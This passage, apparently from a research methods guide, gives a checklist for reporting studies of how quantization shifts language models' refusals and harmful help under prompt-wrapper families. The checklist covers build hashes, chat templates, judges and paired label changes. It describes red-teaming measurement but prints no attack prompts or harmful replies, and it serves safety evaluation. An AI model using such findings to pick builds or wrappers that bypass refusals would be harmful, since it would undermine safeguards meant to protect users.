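The summary needs enough detail for someone else to rebuild the files and recalculate the results, but this doesn't require publishing harmful replies. Kaya released the code, the prompt identifiers and every label, but withheld the replies.

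| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Build | A hash (digital fingerprint) of the quantized file and of the original weights |
| Quantizer | Name, version, block or group size, layers kept at higher precision, and any calibration text or importance matrix |
| Bits per weight | The measured value for each file, with the format's name and nominal value |
| Chat template | The exact template and system prompt, including any automatic text (Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date) |
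| Runtime | Program, version, hardware and batch size, and whether two runs of the original gave identical text |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings, seeds and samples per prompt |
| Token cap | The limit on reply length and the share of replies that reached it |
| Prompts | Source and number of requests, number of wordings per family, the structure of each wrapper, and who writes the first words of the reply |
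| Judge | Model, version, temperature, instructions and treatment of partial answers |
| Human labels | Number, sampling method, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each build and family |
| Counts per cell | Refusals, harmful help, incoherent replies and other replies for every model, build and family, with any overlap |
| Paired changes | Labels that changed towards and away from harmful help, compared with the original |
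| Harmless requests | The same counts for harmless requests in each wrapper |
| Curves | One for each model, family and quantizer, in points and log-odds, with intervals and the amplification at each step |
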